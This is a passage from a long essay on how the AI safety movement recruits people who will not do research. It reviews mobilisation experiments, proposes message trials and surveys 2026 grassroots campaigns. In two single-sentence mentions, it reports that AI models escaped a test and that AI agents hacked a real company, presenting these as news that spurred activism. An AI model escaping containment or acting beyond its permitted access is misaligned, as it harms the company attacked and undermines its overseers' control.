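For the third, callers phoned people who had attended an earlier event and invited them to the next one. The callers first asked some of them what they had thought of the last event and what it had done for them. Magee reports that 1.4% of people who got the ordinary call came to the next event, compared with 11.0% of those who had the longer conversation. Commons Library gives 12.5% and 42%. Magee's figures may cover everyone on the call list and Commons Library's only people who spoke to a caller, but then the callers must have reached about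 11% of the first group and 26% of the second, and that difference would need explaining. The longer conversation clearly helped, but it may have multiplied attendance by about three or by about eight.

Everyone in these experiments already had some connection with the group, and a recruiter can't thank a stranger for her past involvement. But in an earlier experiment by Han, which Magee also describes, four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support a clean-water campaign. When the assistants gave only facts about pollution, 49% donated, compared with 68% when they also described a lake where they had learned to swim as children. The assistants knew which appeal they were making, though, and may have made the personal one more warmly.

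AI safety fellowships could try something similar with the applicants they reject. Applicants have often explained at length why they worry about AI, so a fellowship could remind them of what they wrote and ask them to write to a politician. They might find this galling from an organisation that has just turned them down. The Commons Library summary raises a related worry, that groups would use such techniques as tricks to get more signatures without building relationships.

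### Telling people how many others are taking part

Someone who hears "We are short of people" learns that few others are helping. That could motivate her, because her own help would count for more, or put her off, if she takes it as a sign that the cause is unpopular or hopeless. Economists call it free-riding when people leave a shared task to others who will do it anyway. If free-riding is common, more people should join when they hear of a shortage than when they hear that many others are already helping.

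In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this on students in Hong Kong around the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The table shows the result for the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys, with numbers calculated from the published percentages.

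| Students' first guess | Marched without hearing the true share | Marched after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Consistent with free-riding, students were less likely to march after learning that they had underestimated how many of their peers planned to go, and more likely to march after learning that they had overestimated it.

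Only 37 students marched, so the percentages are less impressive than they look. The increase in the second row is measured against a comparison group in which only one person marched, though about a quarter had planned to. A few more marchers in that group would have made the effect much smaller. The fall in the first row narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Still, both results support the same conclusion, and together they are hard to explain by chance.

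Cantoni and colleagues suggest other reasons for staying away from a big march. Students thought a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier at a small protest. Fear of a crackdown is unlikely to affect someone deciding whether to write to her senator about AI.

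Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, ran a similar experiment with a major party in western Europe before a national election. They surveyed 1,411 supporters and told half of them that 37% of party members planned to go door-to-door canvassing. The supporters' median guess had been 10%. Canvassers recorded each door in a phone app, so the researchers could see both what people said they would do and what they did.

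Supporters who heard the figure knocked on 38% fewer doors, about 22 on average instead of 35, though the estimate is imprecise and the true drop could be close to zero. They were not significantly less likely to canvass at all, so the news seems mainly to have led canvassers to knock on fewer doors. The effect came from people with weak ties to the party, while those with strong ties showed no consistent response. The party had been emailing supporters "Everybody goes from door to door!" on the theory that enthusiasm spreads, but this may have backfired with the less attached ones.

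A minority of supporters learned that the party had fewer willing canvassers than they had guessed. They most resemble an audience hearing that a movement is short of people, and they did not respond by canvassing more. If anything, they also canvassed less, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, by the same researchers (Hager, Hensel and colleagues), found that the response can differ between movements. The study recruited 1,464 people through Facebook before two rallies by Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing German party, and the left-leaning counter-protests against them. Each person saw either a low or a high expert forecast of turnout on their own side, such as 5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin. The high forecast made AfD supporters about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would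 go, and counter-protesters about 6 points more likely.

The researchers think the counter-protesters were more attracted by a crowd because they had more fun at protests and knew more people who protested. One of the counter-protests was a procession with electronic music, while the AfD's rallies consisted of speeches. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of what happened at four events. The study also mostly measured intentions. The researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few people from Berlin and nobody from Erfurt, the other city, did so.

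A shortage can motivate people, but the evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from 18 students in Hong Kong and some AfD supporters' stated plans. Newcomers to AI safety probably have weak ties to it, like the canvassers who did less when they thought others were doing plenty. Telling newcomers that few people have contacted their representatives about AI might therefore motivate them. If people in the movement were friends who went to events together, news of a good turnout might work better.

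In all these experiments, the people who heard the number could help relieve the shortage, since almost anyone can march or knock on doors. "Talent-constrained" describes a shortage that most listeners can't relieve, so the experiments provide little evidence about its effect on them.

### Danger, hope and being useful

Recruiters for AI safety often begin with the danger. According to Magee, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline tested that approach for climate change in emails to 101,451 people. Some emails included a paragraph on how climate change threatened the reader's food supply, and others included one on how it threatened the reader's health. Both paragraphs shifted readers' opinions in favour of environmental action but reduced petition signatures, by 15% and 13% respectively. Levine and Kline think that people who imagine being harmed feel they have less time and money to spare.

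If the same thing happens in AI safety, a recruiter who judges a message by how worried people are afterwards could choose one that makes them do less. But higher food prices are a very different threat from human extinction, and frightening messages don't always backfire. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson report that voter turnout experiments have found little difference between positive and negative wording. They also cite a large field experiment in which people were more likely to contact the president about an opportunity than about a threat.

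In another experiment in Magee's report, Levine and Cindy Kam sent letters to 11,895 potential donors to a healthcare charity. Describing the charity's plans increased donations, but describing its past successes did not. When the researchers surveyed people about the letters, they found that past success made readers wonder what difference one more donation would make. Calling AI safety "talent-constrained" could have the same effect on donors.

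Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 US residents and measured public, political and financial advocacy. The most consistently effective message stressed that people can make a difference together and that taking part feels good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. A group that copied it should expect a smaller gain, because that figure is the largest effect on any one kind of advocacy and the best result among 17 messages is usually due partly to luck.

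*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Those that stressed social relevance, or why the issue matters to people the reader knows, were the most effective at getting people to share news articles. Sharing an article takes seconds, so a message that achieves this may not get anyone to attend a meeting.

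*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study, shows how wide that gap can be. Participants took a 12-week video course designed to make them more likely to become climate activists. By the end, they felt more emotionally engaged and had more faith in what they could do, personally and as a group, but they did not go to more activism events. Interviews suggested that they were tired of Zoom and had wanted more contact with other people.

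Surveys link efficacy to activism, but here the researchers raised efficacy and attendance stayed the same. Making people feel more capable may therefore not fix AI safety's recruiting. The result also weakens the argument that talk of aptitude drives supporters away by making them feel less capable. If raising people's confidence doesn't bring them to events, lowering it a little may not keep them away. But this evidence comes from one online course that participants found isolating, so it doesn't settle either question.

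Appeals to duty had a more encouraging result in *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*. Participants recorded their climate actions in an app, and some also received moral arguments for acting. Those who received the arguments took civic and political action at an estimated 34% higher rate. The difference looks smaller when measured in days, as they recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 for everyone else. These actions included looking up information and talking to friends, as well as more demanding steps such as joining a campaign group.

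### Does it matter what you call people?

Of all these researchers, Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) came closest to telling people where they stand in a movement. They asked an advocacy group's Twitter followers to sign a petition. Some received a private message that addressed them as followers, and others one that addressed them as organisers. Both messages greatly increased support for the petition, with no detectable difference between them, while public tweets had no effect.

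Baron, Foos and colleagues found something similar in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops*, when they tested emails asking an advocacy group's supporters to pressure legislators. The emails worked, but receiving one mattered more than which message it contained.

These results should reassure anyone who worries that one badly chosen word will drive supporters away from AI safety. A group that spends months perfecting a slogan would probably do better to ask more people directly. But both studies tested only mild variations, such as calling somebody a follower instead of an organiser. All the messages also asked the reader to do something, unlike a page that appeals only for exceptional researchers.

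### Who turns up, and who comes back?

Stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did. Among the party supporters, 49% intended to canvass and 12% did. People who sign a petition don't always follow through either. J-PAL's *Mobilizing Group Membership* describes a professional association in which 280 people had signed the petition for a new section but had not paid to join it.

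Few studies follow people for long enough to see who stays. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) is an exception. In this study, randomly chosen Hong Kong students received an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Students who went because of it were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. This supports Munson's view, based on interviews with anti-abortion activists, that people can become committed by taking part. A message that discourages a newcomer from attending her first event may therefore also keep her from later events that the first would have led to.

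The table sorts the main experiments by how much they asked of people.

| What people did | Experiments that measured it |
|---|---|
| Said they would take part | Hager and colleagues on canvassing; Hager and colleagues on German protests |
| Signed a petition or pledge | Han; Coppock and colleagues |
| Turned up or knocked on doors | Han; Cantoni and colleagues, from students' own reports; Hager and colleagues, from the canvassing app; Castiglione and colleagues, from observation |
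| Protested again a year later | Bursztyn and colleagues |

### A trial of aptitude language

An advocacy group with a large mailing list could test directly whether talk of aptitude drives away allies. It would email everyone on the list about AI, asking them to write to their political representative. The emails would be identical except for one paragraph, which would vary randomly between recipients.

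| Version | What the paragraph says |
|---|---|
| Plain | More background on AI, with nothing about who is needed |
| Shortage of researchers | The field is talent-constrained and needs more skilled researchers |
| High threshold | Some people in the field think only exceptionally able people can do the research |
| High threshold with an invitation | The same, but anyone can help by writing to a politician |
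| Shortage of letter-writers | Few people have written to a politician about this, and the group needs more to do so |

The paragraphs should all be true and equally long. Comparing the second with the third would separate the effect of the slogan from that of a claim about ability. The fourth would test whether a simple invitation offsets any discouragement, and the fifth would test the effect of mentioning the kind of shortage that seems to have motivated students in Hong Kong.

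The trial would have to be large. If 5% of people who get the plain version write to a politician, the group would need about 6,700 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. With five versions, that is roughly 34,000 people, a third of the number Levine and Kline emailed. If the plain and high-threshold versions then did equally well, the group could rule out a loss of more than about 15% of letter-writers, but not a smaller loss. The group should name that comparison as the main one before the trial starts, because some pair of the five versions is fairly likely to show a statistically significant difference by chance.

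Subscribers to an AI safety newsletter already have some interest in the subject, so the group should repeat the test on people who have never heard from the group. Advertisements could bring them to a web page that shows each visitor a randomly chosen version of the appeal. Randomising the advertisements instead would be less reliable, because advertising platforms choose who sees each one and might show different versions to different kinds of people.

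Letters sent through the group's website would be the main outcome, because the group can count them without asking anyone. It could also record donations and event registrations, then check after three months and after a year who was still subscribed and who had acted again. In a short survey, the group could ask whether people felt able to help and whether they felt welcome, with separate questions about research jobs and about the cause. It should send the survey to only a random part of the sample, because being asked might change what people do. The group should also record gender, because job advertisements asking for brilliance put women off more than men.

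To be fair to people who defend a high bar, the trial should also measure the gains they hope for. Each email could link to a page about research careers, and a fellowship's reviewers could score the applications without knowing which version of the email each applicant had read. People could then use the data to compare researchers gained with allies lost.

Attendance is harder to study by email because so few recipients attend events. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% would take about 35,000 people for each version of the email. An easier test would vary the confirmation message sent to people who have already registered for an introductory event. If 40% of them normally attend, about 1,500 people for each version would be enough to detect a fall to 35%.

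Researchers can't ethically tell randomly chosen newcomers that they probably aren't clever enough, so a trial can't reproduce the remark that Lawrence Chan heard in 2015, but it could test the opposite approach. Organisers could ask the hosts of randomly chosen events to talk with each newcomer about what worries them and what they would like to do about it, much as Han's callers did, while other hosts carried on as usual. They could then count how many newcomers came to a second event.

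## How does AI safety now recruit people who will not do research?

On 25 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, which advises people who worry about AI but can't change jobs. Wiblin (2026) lists seven projects that "millions can help with". The first three are telling friends, family and colleagues about your concerns, posting about them on social media, and writing to, phoning or visiting elected representatives. He tells readers to pick one project and start that week. He spends two sentences on careers, saying that switching to full-time work on the problem is fantastic but most people can't.

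Being an ordinary member of the public helps with some of this work. Wiblin believes somebody is paying for bot accounts that oppose AI regulation, to convince journalists and politicians that most people oppose it too. He wants real people to respond by posting their own views. AI professionals can't do this for them, because there are "far too few" professionals and the point is to show what everyone else thinks. This is also a claim about a shortage, but one that almost any reader could help fill.

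In 2015, Todd thought a lack of safety researchers was holding the field back. Wiblin thinks the field now lacks voters who care enough to make AI safety their government's top priority. He estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that they depend on machines from a handful of factories, so a government with that priority could stop them fairly easily.

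80,000 Hours has added this message to its older one without replacing it. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still offers career paths and job listings, and Wiblin's sentence about full-time work links to it. A separate article for people staying in their jobs is a sensible answer to the organization's old difficulty serving two audiences on one website. The article's readers are still a fairly select group. Wiblin tells them that people take their cues from "smart people who they trust", evidently meaning the readers themselves, and that by speaking up they might lead someone else to take a full-time role.

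### What the groups ask for

Several other organisations now recruit the public directly, and they differ most in how much time they ask for. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* takes a minute or two. Visitors sign a two-sentence statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, and give their name, email address, country and postcode. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

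YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them are promoting the pledge. They include Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. The total counts people once for each of these channels they follow, and it measures how many might hear about the pledge rather than how many will sign it.

In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell, which would ask slightly more of people. They would join by endorsing a statement, not yet written, that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and then "make noise" in whatever way suited them. Her suggestions include talking to family at Thanksgiving, contacting politicians, wearing bell earrings and ringing real bells across a city at eight every evening. Members' main task would be to recruit more members.

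The size of a group like this depends on how many people each member recruits. If the first 100 members recruit an average of half a person each, and their recruits do the same, the group will stop growing at about 200. With an average of 0.9 it will reach 1,000, and above 1 it will keep growing until it runs out of willing people. Grace suggests recording who recruited whom, partly for leaderboards. Those records would also show whether Firebell was growing through its members or only through publicity.

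PauseAI, a campaign founded in 2023 to halt the development of the most advanced AI, asks for much more. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns and given public talks. She has also put her astrophysics degree on hold, which few supporters will do. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a PauseAI conference where members made signs, practised lobbying, met politicians and protested. Local organisers shared methods such as recruiting at festivals and following up repeatedly with representatives who hadn't replied.

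Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, wants AI safeguards to be a real issue in the 2028 American presidential election. It is looking for volunteers who can give time regularly and lead a team or project, especially students, parents and people in small cities or rural areas. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams. The organisation thinks the main bottleneck is political will, which people who don't do research can help build.

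These tasks take patience and some nerve, and a person can learn most of them in an afternoon. Lack of time is a bigger obstacle than lack of ability. Someone with two jobs and small children has time to sign a pledge but probably not to run a chapter.

Humans in Control also shows that experienced organisers exist outside the usual AI safety networks. In August 2026, its founder, Vael Gates, handed over to Jon Warnow, who had co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March. Żurek had thought such people were hard to find, but Warnow found the organisation himself after becoming worried about advanced AI.

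Other campaigns recruit whole organisations. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. A teachers' union can ask members to take part through colleagues they already know, which is how most people join movements. But a union leader's signature requires nothing of the members, and many may never hear about it.

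### Who pays for it

Vael Gates published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), a roundup of grassroots groups, on the same day as Wiblin's article. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims, so the roundup is more useful as a directory than as evidence of what the groups have achieved.

Gates, who used to do this work full-time, argues that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and that this may be the most underfunded area given its urgency. Groups that are always short of money can become too cautious to act even when they could achieve a lot. Gates wants donors to act within weeks, since transferring money takes time and using it to build a campaign takes longer.

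The available figures support the claim about money, although it comes from the founder of a grassroots group, who is likely to think well of such groups. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, puts PauseAI's total funding at $715,000 as of December 2025. That is less than half of one per cent of what Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025 alone. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund on the other side, reports raising more than $75 million, over a hundred times PauseAI's total. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026 and called funding its bottleneck. Its British branch had funding only until the middle of the year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. One reader, who had not known the branch was doing so well with members of Parliament, asked whether it had a month to find £25,000.

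None of this shows that more money would produce many more supporters. To show that, we would need to know how many active members each group has and what it cost to recruit them, and such figures are scarce. According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI has 16 national chapters and local groups in more than 30 cities, but a chapter could have four members or 200.

### Did the field shut the public out?

In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that AI safety had excluded the public "by design". ("Normies" is a mildly rude word for ordinary people.) Transformer, an online publication about AI, disclosed in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a source fairly close to the movement.

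Transformer gives two reasons for the exclusion. People in the field believed that a small group of very smart people could save the world without help, and they worried that publicity would make things worse. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned readers about the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, so people had reason to think that a famous warning could speed up the race. Keeping quiet for this reason would have lost the field allies even if nobody in it had ever mentioned talent.

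The article cites a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent experts what mistakes the AI safety community was making. Their most common complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. A couple of them blamed effective altruists for dismissing public outreach in favour of technical work. Richard Ngo said the field had put fundraising and private deals ahead of its public image, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary pursuit of power. The experts were hand-picked and can't represent the whole field, and "insular" could mean that the community ignored academics or that it ignored voters. In the published answers, no expert said that talk of ability had driven anyone away.

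In *robo's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong user made a blunter criticism, which they described as a gut feeling. The user wrote that people who wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI had spent a decade researching how to build AI, and had considered it "gauche" to ask governments to ban the dangerous kind. When the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation, the user wrote, these people had no plan. Two years later, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reported that its writer could still think of almost no major AI safety organisation that had tried activism or building coalitions. Until recently, PauseAI had been the only exception the writer knew of. When the writer last checked, a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, about as many as worked full-time in the field in 2025.

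AI safety research teams tend to hire people they already know, but a campaign needn't be limited in this way, because nobody has to vet the people who write to their senators. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he has to vet an applicant who is "literally a random person from the internet".

Even an open invitation can be hard for outsiders to accept. In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a protest called Stop the AI Race. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. Attending required no special talent, but it helped to have followed the AI safety debate for several years. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", which makes sense to people who remember that OpenAI's board used similar words when it dismissed Sam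 Altman in 2023. A central demand was that companies promise to pause if all the others did.

According to the same article, a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so the women missing from the crowd may be more worried than the men who came. If women are also more willing to join when they see other women, as in the job experiments by Lourenco and colleagues, a rally that is mostly men will have trouble recruiting them regardless of what is in its leaflets.

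The longest-standing insiders have also changed their approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the March protest. By November, MIRI was advertising to the public and planning to show its film in cinemas.

### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement could do AI safety more harm than good. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation. A badly run movement could damage both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI to neglect the risk of human extinction, because popular proposals, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy.

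Leicht also doubts that people without much background can contribute usefully to a discussion of extinction risk. He comes close to setting a minimum standard for allies, although the standard is knowledge, not intelligence. He admits that the gap between insiders and everyone else is a problem and says he has no solution.

Some evidence supports his worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online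 forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The public might quickly come to associate a campaign with its worst follower after such an attack, though a single attack isn't enough to tell whether campaigning makes violence more likely.

A related warning, attributed to Richard Ngo, is that AI safety could come to resemble environmentalism, with a wider reach but little support among the most competent people in the relevant fields. In this scenario, activists tell machine-learning researchers who visit AI safety gatherings that they are "worse than Hitler". Critics of the talent-constrained framing have the opposite concern, that courting experts will put off the public.

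Someone who had organised school climate strikes disagreed with the comparison. The strikers' slogan was "listen to the science", and scientists and mainstream climate activists still support each other. The person who gave the warning replied that they had also been thinking of activists who block roads, and of the cold welcome an oil executive might get if he came to learn how to cut his company's emissions. Each description fits some part of the climate movement. A movement can keep the respect of scientists who study a danger while infuriating the engineers whose work creates it. That is more awkward for AI safety than for the climate movement, because many AI safety experts work for the companies the movement wants to slow down.

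### How the organisers reply

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks politics will affect AI safety whether or not the field takes part. He told Transformer that Congress will do something about AI regardless, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. He expects crowds to turn out over jobs, surveillance and children, and regards these issues as symptoms of a few people having too much power over a dangerous technology.

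Sherman makes a similar argument in terms of "side roads". His main concern is extinction, but he wants to approach the subject through people who are worried about their children or the data centre behind the school. Akshyae Singh, who runs an eight-week fellowship for online video creators, disagrees with Leicht about how hard the subject is, and says parents with no technical background can follow the explanation.

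People who join over other concerns may not come to worry about losing control of AI. Team Human quotes several creators on why they signed a pledge to slow AI down. One cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped a test and hacked a real company. Another wants to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, and a third wants to fight misinformation. Only the first reason clearly concerns losing control of AI. But all three signed the same demand, so their differences would matter only if politicians passed, say, a law on misinformation and did nothing more.

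Pull The Plug's *About Us* shows that a popular campaign can have concerns far from those of AI safety. The British group, set up by what it calls "ordinary people", worries about AI's effects on industries, communities and the environment. It wants citizens' assemblies that can make binding decisions on AI. Such an assembly could vote to halt superintelligence or instead spend its time on water use and copyright.

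The campaigns try to stay on the subject in different ways. Grace wants to tie Firebell to one simple statement so that its message is less likely to drift. Humans in Control talks about job losses, scams and child safety, then tries to connect them to loss of control. It says one reason it might fail is that people may care about present harms but not want to organise around loss of control. It relies on training and clear messages to stop volunteers from campaigning for policies that don't help.

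Grace is less worried about bad policy than Leicht is. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argued that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much, and that clumsy regulation would very often slow AI down by accident. She also thinks people exaggerate the danger of involving the public, as if it were "a kind of wild and crazy god". This is probably the main disagreement between the two sides. A ban on data centres is a partial success for someone who wants AI development to slow down by almost any means, but for someone who wants a few well-designed rules, it uses up political attention and may turn the industry against those rules.

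Another reason PauseAI US makes a large demand is that it expects most of its influence to come from making more moderate safety measures seem possible by comparison, whether or not it gets the treaty it wants. Leicht could reply that a large demand can also make moderates look extreme by association.

Some critics also fear that campaigning will turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the LessWrong user garrison argued that a politician who adopts an already popular policy gains support without harming the policy. The evidence is a few recent American examples, such as right-wing commentators who agreed with Sanders about surveillance cameras while insulting him. The argument also assumes that voters care a good deal about AI, and the polls are less clear about that.

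### Worried people who do nothing

According to Wiblin, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want more careful development. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of American voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. If the same share of the country's roughly 170 million registered voters agree, about 115 million people support the campaigners' main demand. A movement with a million active American members would have recruited less than 1% of them.

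People can tell a pollster they support a policy they rarely think about, though. Transformer reports that an NBC News poll found that voters view AI more negatively overall than they view the immigration agency ICE. But in Seismic's 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Most people dislike where AI is going and would be happy for somebody to slow it down, but they worry mainly about harms other than extinction.

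None of these polls asked worried people what they had done about it or why they hadn't done more, and the campaigners' explanations differ. Wiblin thinks the issue isn't yet "extremely important" to them. Sherman thinks they need to believe "they can make a difference". The research on other movements suggests that many are waiting to be asked. A survey could test these explanations fairly cheaply by asking people who support a pause whether they had contacted a politician, whether anyone had ever suggested it, and whether they thought it would help. Asking whether they thought people like them had anything to offer would also give the first direct measure of how common discouraged allies are.

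### Untested messages

Published tests that measure what people do after hearing about AI risk are hard to find. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, says it is developing campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action", but its description of the work gives no evidence for this. Singh complained to Transformer that people in AI safety seldom try anything without concrete evidence that it will work. The field is now running national campaigns on untested messages, but the people running them are mostly not the ones Singh had in mind.

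MIRI's film shows why testing would help. One critic, in *rcc's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anybody. It stirs up feelings about human extinction, which everyone already opposes, and then asks viewers to act against something else. Another user thought the film was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI might kill everyone. Both were guessing how strangers would react. MIRI could measure the reactions by showing the film in randomly chosen cities and comparing how many people there and elsewhere visited its website or wrote to a politician.

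A similar test could be run on the dispute between Leicht and the organisers. Humans in Control planned a day of action for 14 November 2026, with volunteers giving a presentation on AI risks in towns across the country. At a later event, it could randomly choose half the towns to open with jobs and child safety, and have the rest open with loss of control. It would then count how many people volunteered in each group of towns and check six months later what they were campaigning for. If opening with jobs and child safety drew twice as many people and most of them went on to campaign about extinction risk, that would support Sherman's claim about side roads, whereas if nearly all of them stuck to jobs, it would support Leicht's view.

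### A better message or a more alarming year?

Most of the grassroots groups that were busy in late 2026 had never presented AI safety as short of talent, so their activity does not show that AI safety gained supporters by dropping that message. PauseAI has welcomed people without technical skills since 2023, and Humans in Control and Team Human addressed the general public from the start. 80,000 Hours changed what it offers ordinary readers in late November, too late to explain what happened in the autumn.

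People who joined a campaign that autumn may also have been responding to the news. AI agents broke into a real company in July. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and Huck reports that Rehman helped organise an emergency protest in response. By the middle of the month, according to Team Human, the heads of the four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown.

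PauseAI's history suggests that a welcoming message isn't enough. After almost three years of open invitations, a protest where the founder of its American branch spoke drew at most a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long tradition of protest. Research programmes attracted far more people while remaining highly selective. According to Transformer, applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years by late 2025. Interest in AI was evidently rising fast enough to fill selective programmes as well as open ones, although talk of talent would not be expected to put off people who apply for research fellowships.

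The groups could do better than this with records they probably already have. PauseAI's invitation stayed much the same throughout 2026, so a jump in its weekly sign-ups after Coxon's resignation would roughly measure the effect of the news alone. 80,000 Hours could compare how many of its readers took some public action before and after Wiblin's article, then subtract the change at PauseAI over the same weeks. This comparison would be crude, because the two audiences differ and there was other news in December. 80,000 Hours would get a cleaner estimate by sending the article to a random half of its subscribers and the careers page to the rest.
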